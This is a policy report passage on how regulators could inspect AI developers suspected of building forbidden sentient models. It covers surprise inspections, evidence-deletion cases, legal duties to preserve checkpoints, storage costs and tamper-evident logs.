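If the inspectors run out of time, they can put a copy of the unsearched data in a sealed envelope and take it to Brussels. The Commission invites the company to watch as it opens the envelope and completes the search. It can instead leave the envelope with the company and return for it on an announced visit.

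### The deleted WhatsApp messages

In February 2023 the Commission decided to inspect International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), an American company, over a suspected fragrance cartel. Inspectors arrived at its French subsidiary 25 days later, on 7 March. News of the inspection had apparently not leaked, since a senior employee still had WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor on his work phone.

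He deleted the messages after learning that he was a target of the inspection, according to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 24 June 2024* (2024). IFF then handed over the phone without mentioning the deletion. The inspectors noticed the deletion when they examined the phone, and they recovered most, possibly all, of the relevant messages. IFF admitted the deletion on the spot and helped with the recovery.

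The Commission considered a fine of 0.30% of turnover appropriate because the deletion was deliberate and the employee was senior. It then halved the rate to 0.15% because IFF had cooperated and accepted liability. IFF's turnover in 2023 was €10.615 billion, so the fine came to €15.9 million. Recovering the messages did not cancel the offence, because IFF had already produced incomplete records, as the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* (2024) explains.

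The inspectors were able to recover the messages because deleted data often remains on a phone for a while. The competitor might also have had a copy. Inspectors could not expect to recover an encrypted checkpoint after someone had destroyed every copy of its key. The case also suggests that an AI regulator should block accounts and collect devices before it tells anyone that they are a target.

### When a fine deters deletion

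Blocking an email account does not help if the company can unblock it without the inspectors knowing. In 2009, European Commission inspectors in Prague told the Czech energy company Energetický a průmyslový holding to block several email accounts. Someone changed a password so that one user could get back in, and the company diverted incoming emails away from the blocked accounts. The Commission fined it and a related company €2.5 million, or 0.25% of turnover.

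Whether a fine of that size deters depends on what the evidence would have proved. Suppose that the evidence would lead to a penalty *S*, that the fine for deleting it is *D*, and that inspectors detect a deletion and recover the data with probability *q*. A company that keeps the evidence pays *S*. A company that deletes it pays *S + D* if the inspectors succeed and nothing if they fail, so its expected cost is *q(S + D)*. Deletion is the more expensive choice only if:

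q > S ÷ (S + D)

EU law caps cartel fines at 10% of turnover and fines for obstructing an inspection at 1%. If a company faced both maximums, inspectors would need to detect and reverse more than 91% of deletions to deter it from deleting evidence. If the obstruction fine were 0.15%, as it was for IFF, they would need to reverse more than 98.5%. But most cartel fines are well below the cap. If the cartel fine were also 1% of turnover, a 1% obstruction fine would deter a company that expected inspectors to succeed more than half the time. The calculation leaves out damage to the company's reputation, employees' fear of dismissal, and the Commission's practice, in some cases, of increasing the cartel fine because of the obstruction.

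An AI regulator would have a harder problem, because it might prove that a developer had deleted a checkpoint but be unable to recover it. The developer would then pay only the penalty for deletion, *D*, and avoid the penalty for the forbidden model, *S*. Even if inspectors detected every deletion, a developer would save money by deleting whenever *D* was smaller than *S*. Under a sentience ban, *S* could include the loss of a licence and of a model that cost hundreds of millions to train, so a fine of 1% of turnover would probably be too small. A legislature could make *D* as heavy as *S*. It could also let the regulator presume that a deleted checkpoint was forbidden unless the developer showed otherwise, although that would be harsh on a developer whose staff had deleted it by accident.

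### The legal right to arrive without warning

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho had refused to let in a workplace-safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court agreed that the inspector needed one, but did not require the agency to suspect a particular violation if it could show that it had chosen the business under a neutral inspection plan. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the business, which preserves the surprise. Inspectors need to get the warrant before they arrive, because an owner who refuses consent would otherwise have time to hide evidence before they return with one.

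The US Supreme Court allows searches without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it upheld a police search of a Brooklyn junkyard, partly because stolen car parts pass through such yards quickly. It required that the government have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, that searches without a warrant be necessary, and that the law limit when, where and what officials may search. An AI regulator could make a stronger argument about speed, because files can be deleted faster than a junkyard can move car parts.

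A law allowing inspections without a warrant might still fail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court said that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. Hotels did not qualify, even though they needed licences and had to follow many rules. A law that licensed work on potentially sentient AI would regulate developers much more closely than hotels, but the Court might not recognise AI development as a fifth such industry, so a regulator would be safer getting a warrant before each visit.

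*Patel* concerned a Los Angeles rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand. The Court struck it down because hotel owners had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. But it added that an officer who reasonably suspects tampering can guard the register until the hearing. One officer can stand next to a paper register, but officials at an AI developer would have to lock the storage and the accounts that control it, then leave the files unread while a judge decided who could see them. This extends the Court's remark by analogy, since the Court was not considering anything on that scale.

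Surprise also depends on people keeping the visit secret. The main US laws on workplace safety and mine safety both make it a crime to give unauthorised advance notice of an inspection, punishable by up to six months in prison. After an explosion killed 29 miners at West Virginia's Upper Big Branch mine in 2010, investigators learned that guards had been radioing warnings when inspectors reached the gate, so miners underground could correct some hazards before the inspectors got to them. The mine's superintendent was later sentenced to 21 months in prison for a conspiracy that included such warnings. At an AI developer, a message in a company chat would reach every engineer just as quickly. An offence modelled on the mining law would need an exception for the instruction to preserve evidence.

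A regulator that has to ask for a warrant in public may lose the element of surprise. On 7 March 2018 the UK's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, demanded access to records at Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy accused of misusing Facebook users' data, and the company missed the deadline. On Monday 19 March Denham announced on television that she would seek a warrant, but the High Court did not grant it until Friday evening. Her officers entered that night, four days after the announcement and 16 days after the first demand. Forensic auditors hired by Facebook had entered the offices on the day of the announcement, and left only after Denham's office asked them to.

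There is no public proof that Cambridge Analytica destroyed evidence during the wait. Denham's office later found that the company had drafted plans to move its data abroad to avoid regulators. The law at the time normally required seven days' written notice before a judge could issue a warrant, except in urgent cases or where notice would defeat the purpose of the search. The Data Protection Act 2018, which became law two months later, allowed the Commissioner to demand immediate access to business premises in some cases of suspected wrongdoing.

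### Privacy and searches that go too far

A search of a company's computers exposes much more than evidence of the suspected offence, including employees' private messages, legal advice and evidence about unrelated products. European courts have mostly accepted these searches but set limits on them.

Courts can limit an inspection to the subjects that inspectors had good grounds to suspect. The In-House Lawyer's *It's a new dawn, it's a new day* describes two 2012 cases, involving the cable makers Nexans and Prysmian, in which the EU's General Court annulled part of the Commission's inspection decision. The decision covered all electric cables, but the Commission had good grounds to suspect a cartel only in high-voltage underground and undersea cables. Nexans also objected to inspectors copying whole hard drives and searching them in Brussels. In 2020 the Court of Justice rejected that objection,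 because the inspectors had to check that each document was relevant before adding it to the case file.

The courts have also tried to stop inspectors using one search to start another. In 2015 the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could inspect the railway company Deutsche Bahn without a judge's prior approval, because judges could review the inspection afterwards. But it annulled two further inspection decisions because officials had told the inspectors before the first search about a suspicion that the first decision did not cover.

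Also in 2015, in *Vinci Construction and GTM v. France*, the European Court of Human Rights considered a French search in which officials had seized whole email accounts, including correspondence with lawyers. It found that France had violated the right to privacy because the judge had not examined the companies' specific complaints about privileged documents.

If a judge reviews a search only afterwards, officials will still remember what they read in any document the judge bars them from using. Requiring a judge's approval beforehand would protect companies better. This would add work before each visit, but it would not weaken the surprise if the judge acted in secret.

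Most of the private material at an AI developer might belong to people unconnected to the case. A chatbot company may hold conversations with hundreds of millions of users, some about their health or marriages. An inspector looking for an undeclared training run would rarely need to read these conversations. A court would probably more readily approve an inspection, especially a routine one, if it excluded them from the start.

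### Who can enter an AI company now

No law gives an authority the power to enter premises to look for sentient AI. Some authorities can enter AI companies for other reasons.

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission different powers over AI models and over the products built on them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models for evaluation and order changes, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. This access can equal or exceed that of the provider's own employees.

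Under these powers, the Commission can demand access from the provider but cannot enter its offices. Its decision must set a time limit, so the provider learns of the evaluation before it starts. The provider also controls which files it connects. This could work well for testing a declared model but would not uncover a secret one. The Commission can also require the provider to turn off logging that would record the evaluators' activity. This keeps the tests confidential, but a regulator looking for deleted evidence would want those logs to keep running.

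The EU AI Act's *Article 75a*, added in July 2026, lets the Commission's AI Office enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy data on any medium, question staff, and seal rooms and records. The power of entry applies to certain AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* described an earlier draft of these powers as comparable to those in competition law. Article 75a refers to EU product-safety rules that allow unannounced visits. The Office can also inspect before opening a formal investigation, which it would have to tell the company about. If the company resists, the police may help, and the Office must get court authorisation where national law requires it. The Office can also order a company to retain data.

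These powers cover AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems used in law enforcement and some high-risk systems. The powers would normally cover a chatbot whose maker also trained the underlying model.

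The AI Office's powers would leave serious gaps for a sentience inspector. The Office can enter premises only in the EU, while many leading developers do most of their work in the United States or China. The AI Act also exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, which is when a developer would be most likely to create a forbidden model. The Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act, which does not mention sentience.

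Article 40 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, lets officials enter an AI company's workplace and examine its records when they investigate a suspected breach. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* adds that the science minister can then order the company to correct or suspend its conduct. Industry objected before the law took effect, and The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported a fear that a single investigation could cripple a start-up. According to the US International Trade Administration, the government has since generally deferred investigations and fines for at least a year, except in exceptional cases. As a result, there is little or no practice to learn from.

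The police have gone further than AI regulators. On 3 February 2026 the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit searched the French offices of X, the social network that carries the chatbot Grok. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercrime Unit of Paris Prosecutors Raid Elon Musk's X Offices in France*, the inquiry began in January 2025 after complaints about X's algorithm and later grew to cover child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes. Agence Europe's *Europol supports French authorities in investigation against social network X* (2026) reports that Europol, the EU's police agency, sent a specialist to help analyse Grok's algorithms. Investigating judges took over the case in May, after X's owner, Elon Musk, missed a summons, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

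A search like this can secure messages, laptops and the names of witnesses. It is less likely to secure a model, because xAI, the company behind Grok, trains its models in the United States. Police also have to suspect a crime before they can search, so their searches cannot replace routine inspections.

In another search in 2026, Indonesian police looked for AI chips at the local arm of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. They found server racks but no chips, according to an unnamed official in AsiaOne's *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). The racks seemed never to have been unpacked, suggesting that chips were never installed there. Investigators believe that many of the company's chips went to China. Thousands of chips are hard to move while inspectors wait outside, but a company may have moved them months earlier. Even then, the unused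 racks were evidence that the chips had gone elsewhere, while inspectors may learn nothing from an empty folder on a server.

### Securing data that is too large to copy

Copying everything is practical for a phone or a few laptops. Denham's office took until October 2020 to finish its investigation into the misuse of data in politics, which covered Cambridge Analytica. It reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data. A developer with 200 full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model would have 2,800 terabytes in those files alone. Inspectors would need 140 drives of 20 terabytes each to hold them, and copying them over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take about 62 hours.

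Inspectors who copied a developer's checkpoints would have trouble using them. Competition inspectors can search documents for a competitor's name, but specialists have to load a checkpoint to examine it. Just holding the weights of a trillion-parameter model in memory takes at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Each copy would also be a target for thieves, and a regulator's evidence room might be easier to break into than the developer's data centre.

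It would be better to secure the files where they are and copy only a small part of them. No regulator has published a procedure for doing this at an AI developer, so the steps below adapt existing practice.

Inspectors would first need to know which storage systems exist and who can delete files from them. They would depend on the developer's staff for much of this information, and the staff may not cooperate. The European Commission inspected the online retailer Temu in Dublin without notice in December 2025, and provisionally found that Temu had failed to supply basic information about its IT systems and certain records (European Commission, *Commission sends Statement of Grounds to Temu over possible obstruction of inspection*). Temu (2026) denies this and says it complied with every request. An AI regulator could reduce the problem by requiring developers to file a map of their storage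 in advance and checking it against cloud bills.

The inspectors would then have an administrator block the accounts that can delete files or destroy keys, starting with those of the other administrators. That administrator would be the last person able to do either, so an inspector with technical training should watch their screen.

Next, the inspectors would take a snapshot of the storage and hash the files in place. Assuming the storage can be read at 200 gigabytes per second and enough processors share the work, hashing one 14-terabyte checkpoint would take 70 seconds, and hashing all 200 would take just under four hours. The inspectors could leave with a list of hashes small enough to fit on a memory stick.

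Inspectors could make later checks faster by dividing each checkpoint into thousands of equal chunks and hashing each one. When they returned, they could rehash 300 chunks chosen at random and compare the results with the original hashes. If someone had altered 1% of the chunks, the sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. A smaller change would be easier to miss, so inspectors would still need to rehash the whole file if it was important to the case.

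A hash can prove that a file has changed but cannot recover a deleted file, so the inspectors would also need sealed storage. They could have the snapshot moved to drives in a locked cage, disconnect the drives from the network and put a seal on the cage door. If the snapshot is encrypted, they would need the developer to deposit a copy of the key with a court or another third party.

The seal would only show that someone had interfered. The energy company E.ON paid €38 million after a Commission seal on one of its doors was broken overnight in 2006. The inspectors had not yet listed the documents in the room, so they could not tell whether any were missing. Inspectors at an AI developer could check the files against their list of hashes.

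Some records are small enough to copy on the first day. The code history, training logs, access records and relevant messages would usually take up far less space than one checkpoint, and inspectors can use them to decide which checkpoints matter. If the logs showed an undeclared run in March, inspectors could select the checkpoints from that run and leave the other files sealed. Specialists could examine the selected checkpoints on the developer's chips, using software the regulator had checked, so that the weights never left the building.

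Inspectors could then announce their visit to examine the sealed files weeks ahead, much as the Commission can leave a sealed envelope with a company and come back for it. The developer would have time to bring in the engineers who understand the model and arrange protection for its secrets, but could no longer change the files unnoticed.

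## Legal duties to keep evidence before any visit

Companies are generally free to delete their own files. A developer that erases a model checkpoint in March may therefore have broken no rule, even if inspectors want to seal and examine it in June.

Three kinds of legal duty limit a company's freedom to delete evidence before an inspection. A standing retention rule requires everyone who does a certain kind of work to keep records for a set time, called the retention period, whether or not anyone suspects them. A preservation order requires one company to keep specified evidence before anyone collects it. In some countries, a company must also keep relevant evidence once it can foresee a lawsuit or an investigation, even if nobody has asked it to.

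### Standing rules for all developers

The EU has detailed standing rules for AI, but they mostly concern paperwork. The EU AI Act's *Article 18* requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, to keep technical documentation. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* requires the provider to keep logs, but these record what the finished system does in use, so they would not reveal an undeclared training run. Both duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. As with general-purpose models, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

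Developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* covers the basic description of each model, and the Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets further terms for the most advanced ones. Departing from the code is not an offence in itself, but a developer that does so must show compliance with the Act in another way.

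In the United States, California and New York have passed similar laws for developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. California passed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York passed the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and was rewritten by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Both laws require developers to publish safety documents. Developers may black out trade secrets and other sensitive passages, but they must keep the full text.

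| Rule | What the developer keeps | Retention period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation of a high-risk system | 10 years after the system reaches the market |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Logs of a high-risk system in use, if the provider controls them | At least 6 months |
| EU code, transparency | Old versions of the model's documentation | 10 years after the model reaches the market |
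| EU code, safety | Descriptions of the model's design, evaluations and safety measures | At least 10 years after the model reaches the market |
| EU code, safety | Information about serious incidents | At least 5 years |
| California and New York | Full text of passages blacked out in published documents | 5 years |

None of these rules requires a developer to keep intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. The rules also mostly don't cover abandoned experiments. The AI Act exempts models still in research, and the ten-year periods start when a model is released, so they never start for an abandoned model. California's law applies as soon as a developer starts a large enough training run, but its retention rule covers only documents that the developer publishes.

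Penalties for losing records are also uneven. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, but its list of punishable acts does not mention failing to keep the blacked-out text. The list does include a developer's breach of its own published safety framework, so a developer that promised in its framework to keep checkpoints could be fined up to $1 million for deleting them. New York's penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50.

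Of the provisions in the EU's code, the security measures come closest to covering checkpoints. Developers that sign the code agree to keep an internal register of every device and location where they store unreleased weights. Inspectors could use this register to identify which storage to lock first. But the code does not say how long an entry must stay in the register after the developer deletes that copy of the weights. The code also calls for encrypting stored weights, which protects them from theft but lets a developer make them unreadable by destroying the key.

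The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code warns in a recital that information about a serious incident may be lost or overwritten by the time the developer learns of the incident, so developers need to record it beforehand. The same argument would support a rule on checkpoints.

A rule written for sentience inspections would have to start when the developer creates a checkpoint, because the forbidden act might be creating the model rather than selling it. The retention period would also have to be longer than the gap between inspections. If inspectors came every two years, as they do to British fertility clinics, and the law required developers to keep logs for only six months, developers could have legally deleted the logs from the first 18 months after the previous visit.

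### Orders to one company

A regulator can use a preservation order to protect files that no standing rule covers. The European Commission has issued several under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. On 17 January 2025, it ordered X to keep internal documents about future changes to its recommender algorithms, which choose the posts users see. The order applied until the end of 2025 or the end of the Commission's investigation, whichever came first, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA*.

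In January 2026, after Grok had produced sexualised images of women and children, the Commission extended the order. X had to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, as GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* reports. The Commission had not yet opened an investigation into Grok, and The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* describes the order as preventive. A regulator can therefore issue an order early, when it is worried but has too little evidence to justify a search. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can fine a platform up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover for disobeying one.

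Grok's checkpoints are arguably "data", but public descriptions of the order do not mention them. An AI regulator would need to name checkpoints in its own order and say whether it covers only existing ones or also those the developer saves later.

After ordering a company to preserve evidence, a regulator still has to obtain it. In December 2024 the Commission ordered TikTok to retain data while it looked into the platform's handling of elections. When it opened formal proceedings later that month, it could demand that data through requests for information, as SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* explains.

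The main weakness of an order is that it warns the company. An honest developer will switch off automatic deletion, and a cautious one will do so to avoid a fine. But a developer hiding a forbidden model learns from the order which files to destroy.

A regulator could avoid warning the developer by sending the preservation order to a company that stores the developer's data. Under the US Stored Communications Act, government agencies can require certain providers of communications and remote computing services to preserve, for 90 days, records they already hold, and can renew the request for another 90. The agency then applies for a court order or other legal authority to obtain the records. If a similar law covered checkpoints, a cloud company could copy a developer's storage before the developer knew of the regulator's interest. This would not work for a developer that stores its checkpoints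 in its own data centre.

### The proposed power in EU competition law

The European Commission's competition inspectors do not yet have a separate power to order companies to preserve evidence. Their powers come from Regulation 1/2003, which took effect in 2004, when investigators still dealt mainly with paper. In July 2025 the Commission asked for views on reforming the regulation. One option in its *EU antitrust procedural rules (revision)* is a "self-standing power" to order companies to preserve digital and physical information, which would let the Commission secure evidence without first sending inspectors.

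McCann FitzGerald's *A New Dawn for Dawn Raids* summarises the 75 responses to the consultation. Supporters said that orders would intrude less than surprise inspections, make companies' duties clearer and let officials collect data more selectively. Opponents said that EU case law already imposes a general duty to preserve evidence. They also worried about the cost of changing their IT systems and about data held outside the EU. Mayer Brown's *A new dawn for dawn raids* (2026) adds that companies cannot easily put all their data on hold, so a very wide order could be a disproportionate burden.

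The argument that orders are unnecessary looks weak for AI, because under a general duty the company decides what is relevant, and its engineers might not realise that an abandoned checkpoint matters. An order can specify the training run and the storage system. It would also establish when the duty began, so a regulator could punish a deletion like the one at the fragrance company IFF even if it happened before inspectors set out. The burden on developers is a more serious objection, because an order to keep every checkpoint could fill a developer's storage, as a long freeze could.

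No new power will take effect soon. The Commission had planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026, but by June it expected a draft in the first half of 2027. Based on the earlier timetable, McCann FitzGerald estimated that the reform would take effect in 2028 at the earliest, so it may now take longer.

### When an investigation is foreseeable

In US federal courts, a party must start preserving evidence when it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. The duty covers information relevant to the dispute and normally lasts until the dispute is over. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and no one can restore or replace the data. The judge can then order measures to repair any harm to the other side, such as letting that side present evidence about the loss.

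The harshest measures require proof that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information. The judge may then presume that the lost information was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury to presume so, or decide the case against that party. A developer that carelessly deleted a checkpoint would avoid these measures even if the checkpoint was the most important evidence in the case.

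Criminal law can apply even before an investigation begins. Under section 1519 of title 18 of the US Code, anyone who knowingly destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years. The law also covers destruction "in contemplation" of a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. If the United States had a federal sentience regulator, an engineer who erased a checkpoint to keep it out of next month's routine inspection could be committing this crime.

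The threat of prison changes the incentive to delete evidence. A company may decide that a fine would cost less than losing a model, but the engineer who deletes the evidence gains little if the model survives and could spend years in prison. A law that carries prison terms might therefore deter the people whose help a dishonest manager needs, provided that they know about it and believe the deletion would be discovered.

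Prosecutors would still have to prove what the engineer intended. Congress passed section 1519 in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron. In 2005 the US Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction under an older law, because the jury instructions did not require jurors to find that the firm knew it was doing wrong. The Court noted that many companies have policies for discarding documents, and that managers may ordinarily tell their staff to follow them. A developer that had deleted every old checkpoint after 30 days for years could likewise say it was just following its usual policy. A standing retention rule would remove that explanation, because the deletion policy itself would be illegal.

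### The order to keep ChatGPT's output

A court ordered OpenAI to stop deleting data during a lawsuit brought by *The New York Times*. The newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models, and it also wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced the articles for users. OpenAI normally erased conversations within 30 days after a user deleted them. The newspaper and other publishers argued that this was destroying evidence, and they suggested that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete the conversation.

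On 13 May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve, until further notice, all output data that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI objected that it was being forced to break its promises to hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. It said the order did not affect business customers with certain contracts. One user tried to join the case and called the order mass surveillance, but Wang refused the request. In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order and pointed out that OpenAI's terms allowed it to keep data for legal reasons.

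The two sides then negotiated an end to the order. In October Wang approved their agreement, which let OpenAI resume its usual deletions from 26 September, about four and a half months after the order began. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved and continue preserving data from some accounts the publishers had identified. The parties also argued about how much of OpenAI's older data the publishers could examine. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, a small sample of the billions it held. Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

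The order came more than 16 months after the lawsuit began and could not restore conversations OpenAI had erased before the order. It was so broad partly because nobody could tell in advance which conversations contained newspaper articles. A regulator would have the same trouble choosing which checkpoints to preserve if it did not know when in training a marker of sentience had appeared.

The privacy objection would be much weaker for checkpoints, which contain no log of users' conversations, although a model can memorise personal details from its training data. Some authorities have ordered companies to delete models because of the personal data used to train them. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo-app company Everalbum destroy algorithms it had developed with users' photos. A law that required developers to keep checkpoints would have to specify whether that duty overrides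 an order to delete them. It could, for example, let a court hold a sealed copy while the company deleted its own.

### What it costs to keep checkpoints

A thousand full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model, at 14 terabytes each, take up 14,000 terabytes, enough to fill 700 drives of 20 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, the price assumed earlier for a freeze, storage would cost $280,000 a month, or about $17 million over five years. At an assumed $1 per terabyte per month, an archive that takes hours to retrieve would cost $840,000 over five years, about as much as leaving the 12,288-chip cluster idle for a day and a half.

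Keeping every checkpoint would cost far more. A 90-day run with hourly saves produces 2,160 checkpoints, or about 30 petabytes. A developer that did twenty such runs a year and kept the checkpoints for five years would eventually hold about 3,000 petabytes, which would cost $3 million a month in the cheap archive or $60 million a month in ordinary storage. Regulators would probably have to let developers keep fewer checkpoints.

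| What the developer keeps from 1,000 checkpoints | Storage | What inspectors lose |
|---|---|---|
| All of them in full | 14 petabytes | Only changes between one save and the next |
| The weights of all of them | 2 petabytes | The ability to resume training, or to repeat part of it to check the logs |
| One in ten, in full | 1.4 petabytes | Anything that appeared and disappeared between the kept checkpoints |
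| Hashes of all of them, and the weights of one in ten | 0.2 petabytes | The contents of the other 900, and the ability to repeat training |

Keeping only the model's weights may be the best trade-off for a sentience regulator, because specialists looking for a global workspace need to examine the model but rarely need to continue its training.

If the developer keeps only a sample of checkpoints, the risk of missing a feature depends on how long the feature lasts. If a marker of sentience were present in only five consecutive checkpoints and the developer kept every tenth one from a random starting point, the sample would include the marker half the time. The developer also should not know in advance which checkpoints it will have to keep, because it could change the model just before saving them. The regulator could require the developer to hold every checkpoint for a week and, during that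 week, tell it which ones to keep for longer.

A thousand 32-byte hashes take up only 32 kilobytes. They would let inspectors identify a copy of a deleted checkpoint if one were later found at a contractor's office, but a hash alone does not establish that the file contained a model.

A developer could also keep only the code, training data and settings, and retrain the model if anyone wanted it. Large training runs are hard to repeat exactly, so the new model might differ from the old one. Retraining would also cost about as much as the original run. Under a sentience ban, a regulator that ordered retraining would be ordering someone to repeat the offence.

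Storage cost matters least for small experiments. A full checkpoint of a program with a million parameters takes 14 megabytes, so a thousand of them would fit on a phone. Inspectors who count chips would also miss these small programs, so a law could require developers to keep every checkpoint below a certain size and a sample of the larger ones. Keeping more checkpoints would also make a random inspection more likely to find a violation.

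### Keeping or deleting a model that might be sentient

For most records, a cautious regulator can err on the side of keeping too much. But if a model might be sentient, both keeping it and deleting it could do harm. Deleting the only checkpoint may destroy both the evidence and the being the law was meant to protect. If the checkpoint is kept, the developer or the state is storing something the law forbade anyone to create.

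The problem becomes easier if the law treats storing a model and running it separately. A checkpoint on a disconnected drive performs no computation. Many theories tie experience to a process, such as broadcasting information through a global workspace, so a stored model would feel nothing under those theories. UK law similarly excludes time in frozen storage from its 14-day limit on keeping an embryo. A sentience law could forbid running a model while requiring the developer to keep its checkpoint.

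Somebody could still run a stored model later. A thief could start thousands of copies, and if the model can suffer, that could be far worse than the original offence. The regulator could reduce this risk by encrypting the checkpoint and splitting the key between itself and a court, so that neither could run the model alone. Each would have to keep its part safe, because losing either one could amount to deleting the model.

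Whether to delete the checkpoint once a case is over depends on why creating such a being is bad. If suffering is the only concern, deletion looks attractive, because a deleted model cannot suffer. If a sentient being also has an interest in continuing to exist, deleting its last copy is closer to killing it. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2022) favours preserving enough information about advanced AI systems to reconstruct them later, when people may be better able to treat them well. Deletion is also the only irreversible choice, which is a good reason to wait while experts disagree.

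It is unclear what a developer would have to keep to preserve a possible being. A thousand checkpoints from one training run might be a thousand possible beings, or one at different stages of its development. If they are one being, keeping the final checkpoint might be enough to preserve it, but inspectors would want earlier ones to find out when a marker appeared. The being might instead exist only in a particular running conversation. The developer would then have to save the conversation and whatever else the program held in memory, as well as the weights.

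Investigators can learn something from a model's stored weights, but they usually have to run the model to see how it processes information, so a test for suffering could cause suffering. The law could treat each examination like an animal experiment, with a licence that limits the number and length of runs and requires investigators to examine the stored weights first. Specialists could also run only part of the network, though they might then miss a feature that depends on the whole.

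In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included safety, research, some users' attachment to older models, and the models' possible welfare. Anthropic also said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences about future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

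Under the commitment, Anthropic can stop offering a model and still keep its weights. The commitment is limited as a source of evidence because it does not cover intermediate checkpoints or abandoned experiments, where a forbidden project would most likely be, and Anthropic could change it without breaking a law. It also gives no protection if the company closes. The AI Act requires EU countries to decide how documents stay available after a provider goes bankrupt. A retention law for possibly sentient models would need a similar rule for weights, because a bankrupt developer's creditors might otherwise sell them to someone who wanted to run them.

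## Records that cannot be rewritten unnoticed, and monitoring between visits

A retention rule can require a developer to keep its training logs, but an engineer with the right password could still rewrite them before a visit. Cryptographers worked out in the early 1990s how to make such changes detectable, and their method costs almost nothing to run. But it works only on what has been recorded. To find out about work that a developer never recorded, a regulator would have to monitor the developer between visits, which is much harder.

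### How a tamper-evident log works

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, took their idea from the laboratory notebook. Scientists who may have to prove when they invented something write in notebooks with numbered, sewn-in pages, because a torn-out page or a squeezed-in line is easy to spot. Haber and Stornetta made tampering with digital records similarly easy to spot by linking each record to the one before it.

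The logging software computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous entry's hash, so every hash depends on all the earlier entries. In a simplified example, a developer logs four training runs, which used 20, 35, 90 and 12 thousand chip-hours. Each entry's "hash" is the last two digits of the number obtained by multiplying the previous hash by 7 and adding the new entry. For the first entry, the previous hash is set to 0.

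| Run | Logged size | Calculation | Hash | Hash if run 3 is changed to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 7 × 0 + 20 = 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 35 | 7 × 20 + 35 = 175 | 75 | 75 |
| 3 | 90 | 7 × 75 + 90 = 615 | 15 | 55 |
| 4 | 12 | 7 × 15 + 12 = 117 | 17 | 97 |

If the developer later changes the third run from 90 to 30, perhaps to bring it below a legal limit, the final hash changes from 17 to 97. An inspector who wrote down the 17 would know that somebody had altered the log.

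A two-digit hash is too weak for real use, because a third entry of 190 would also give 15. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte hash, and nobody has found two inputs that give the same hash.

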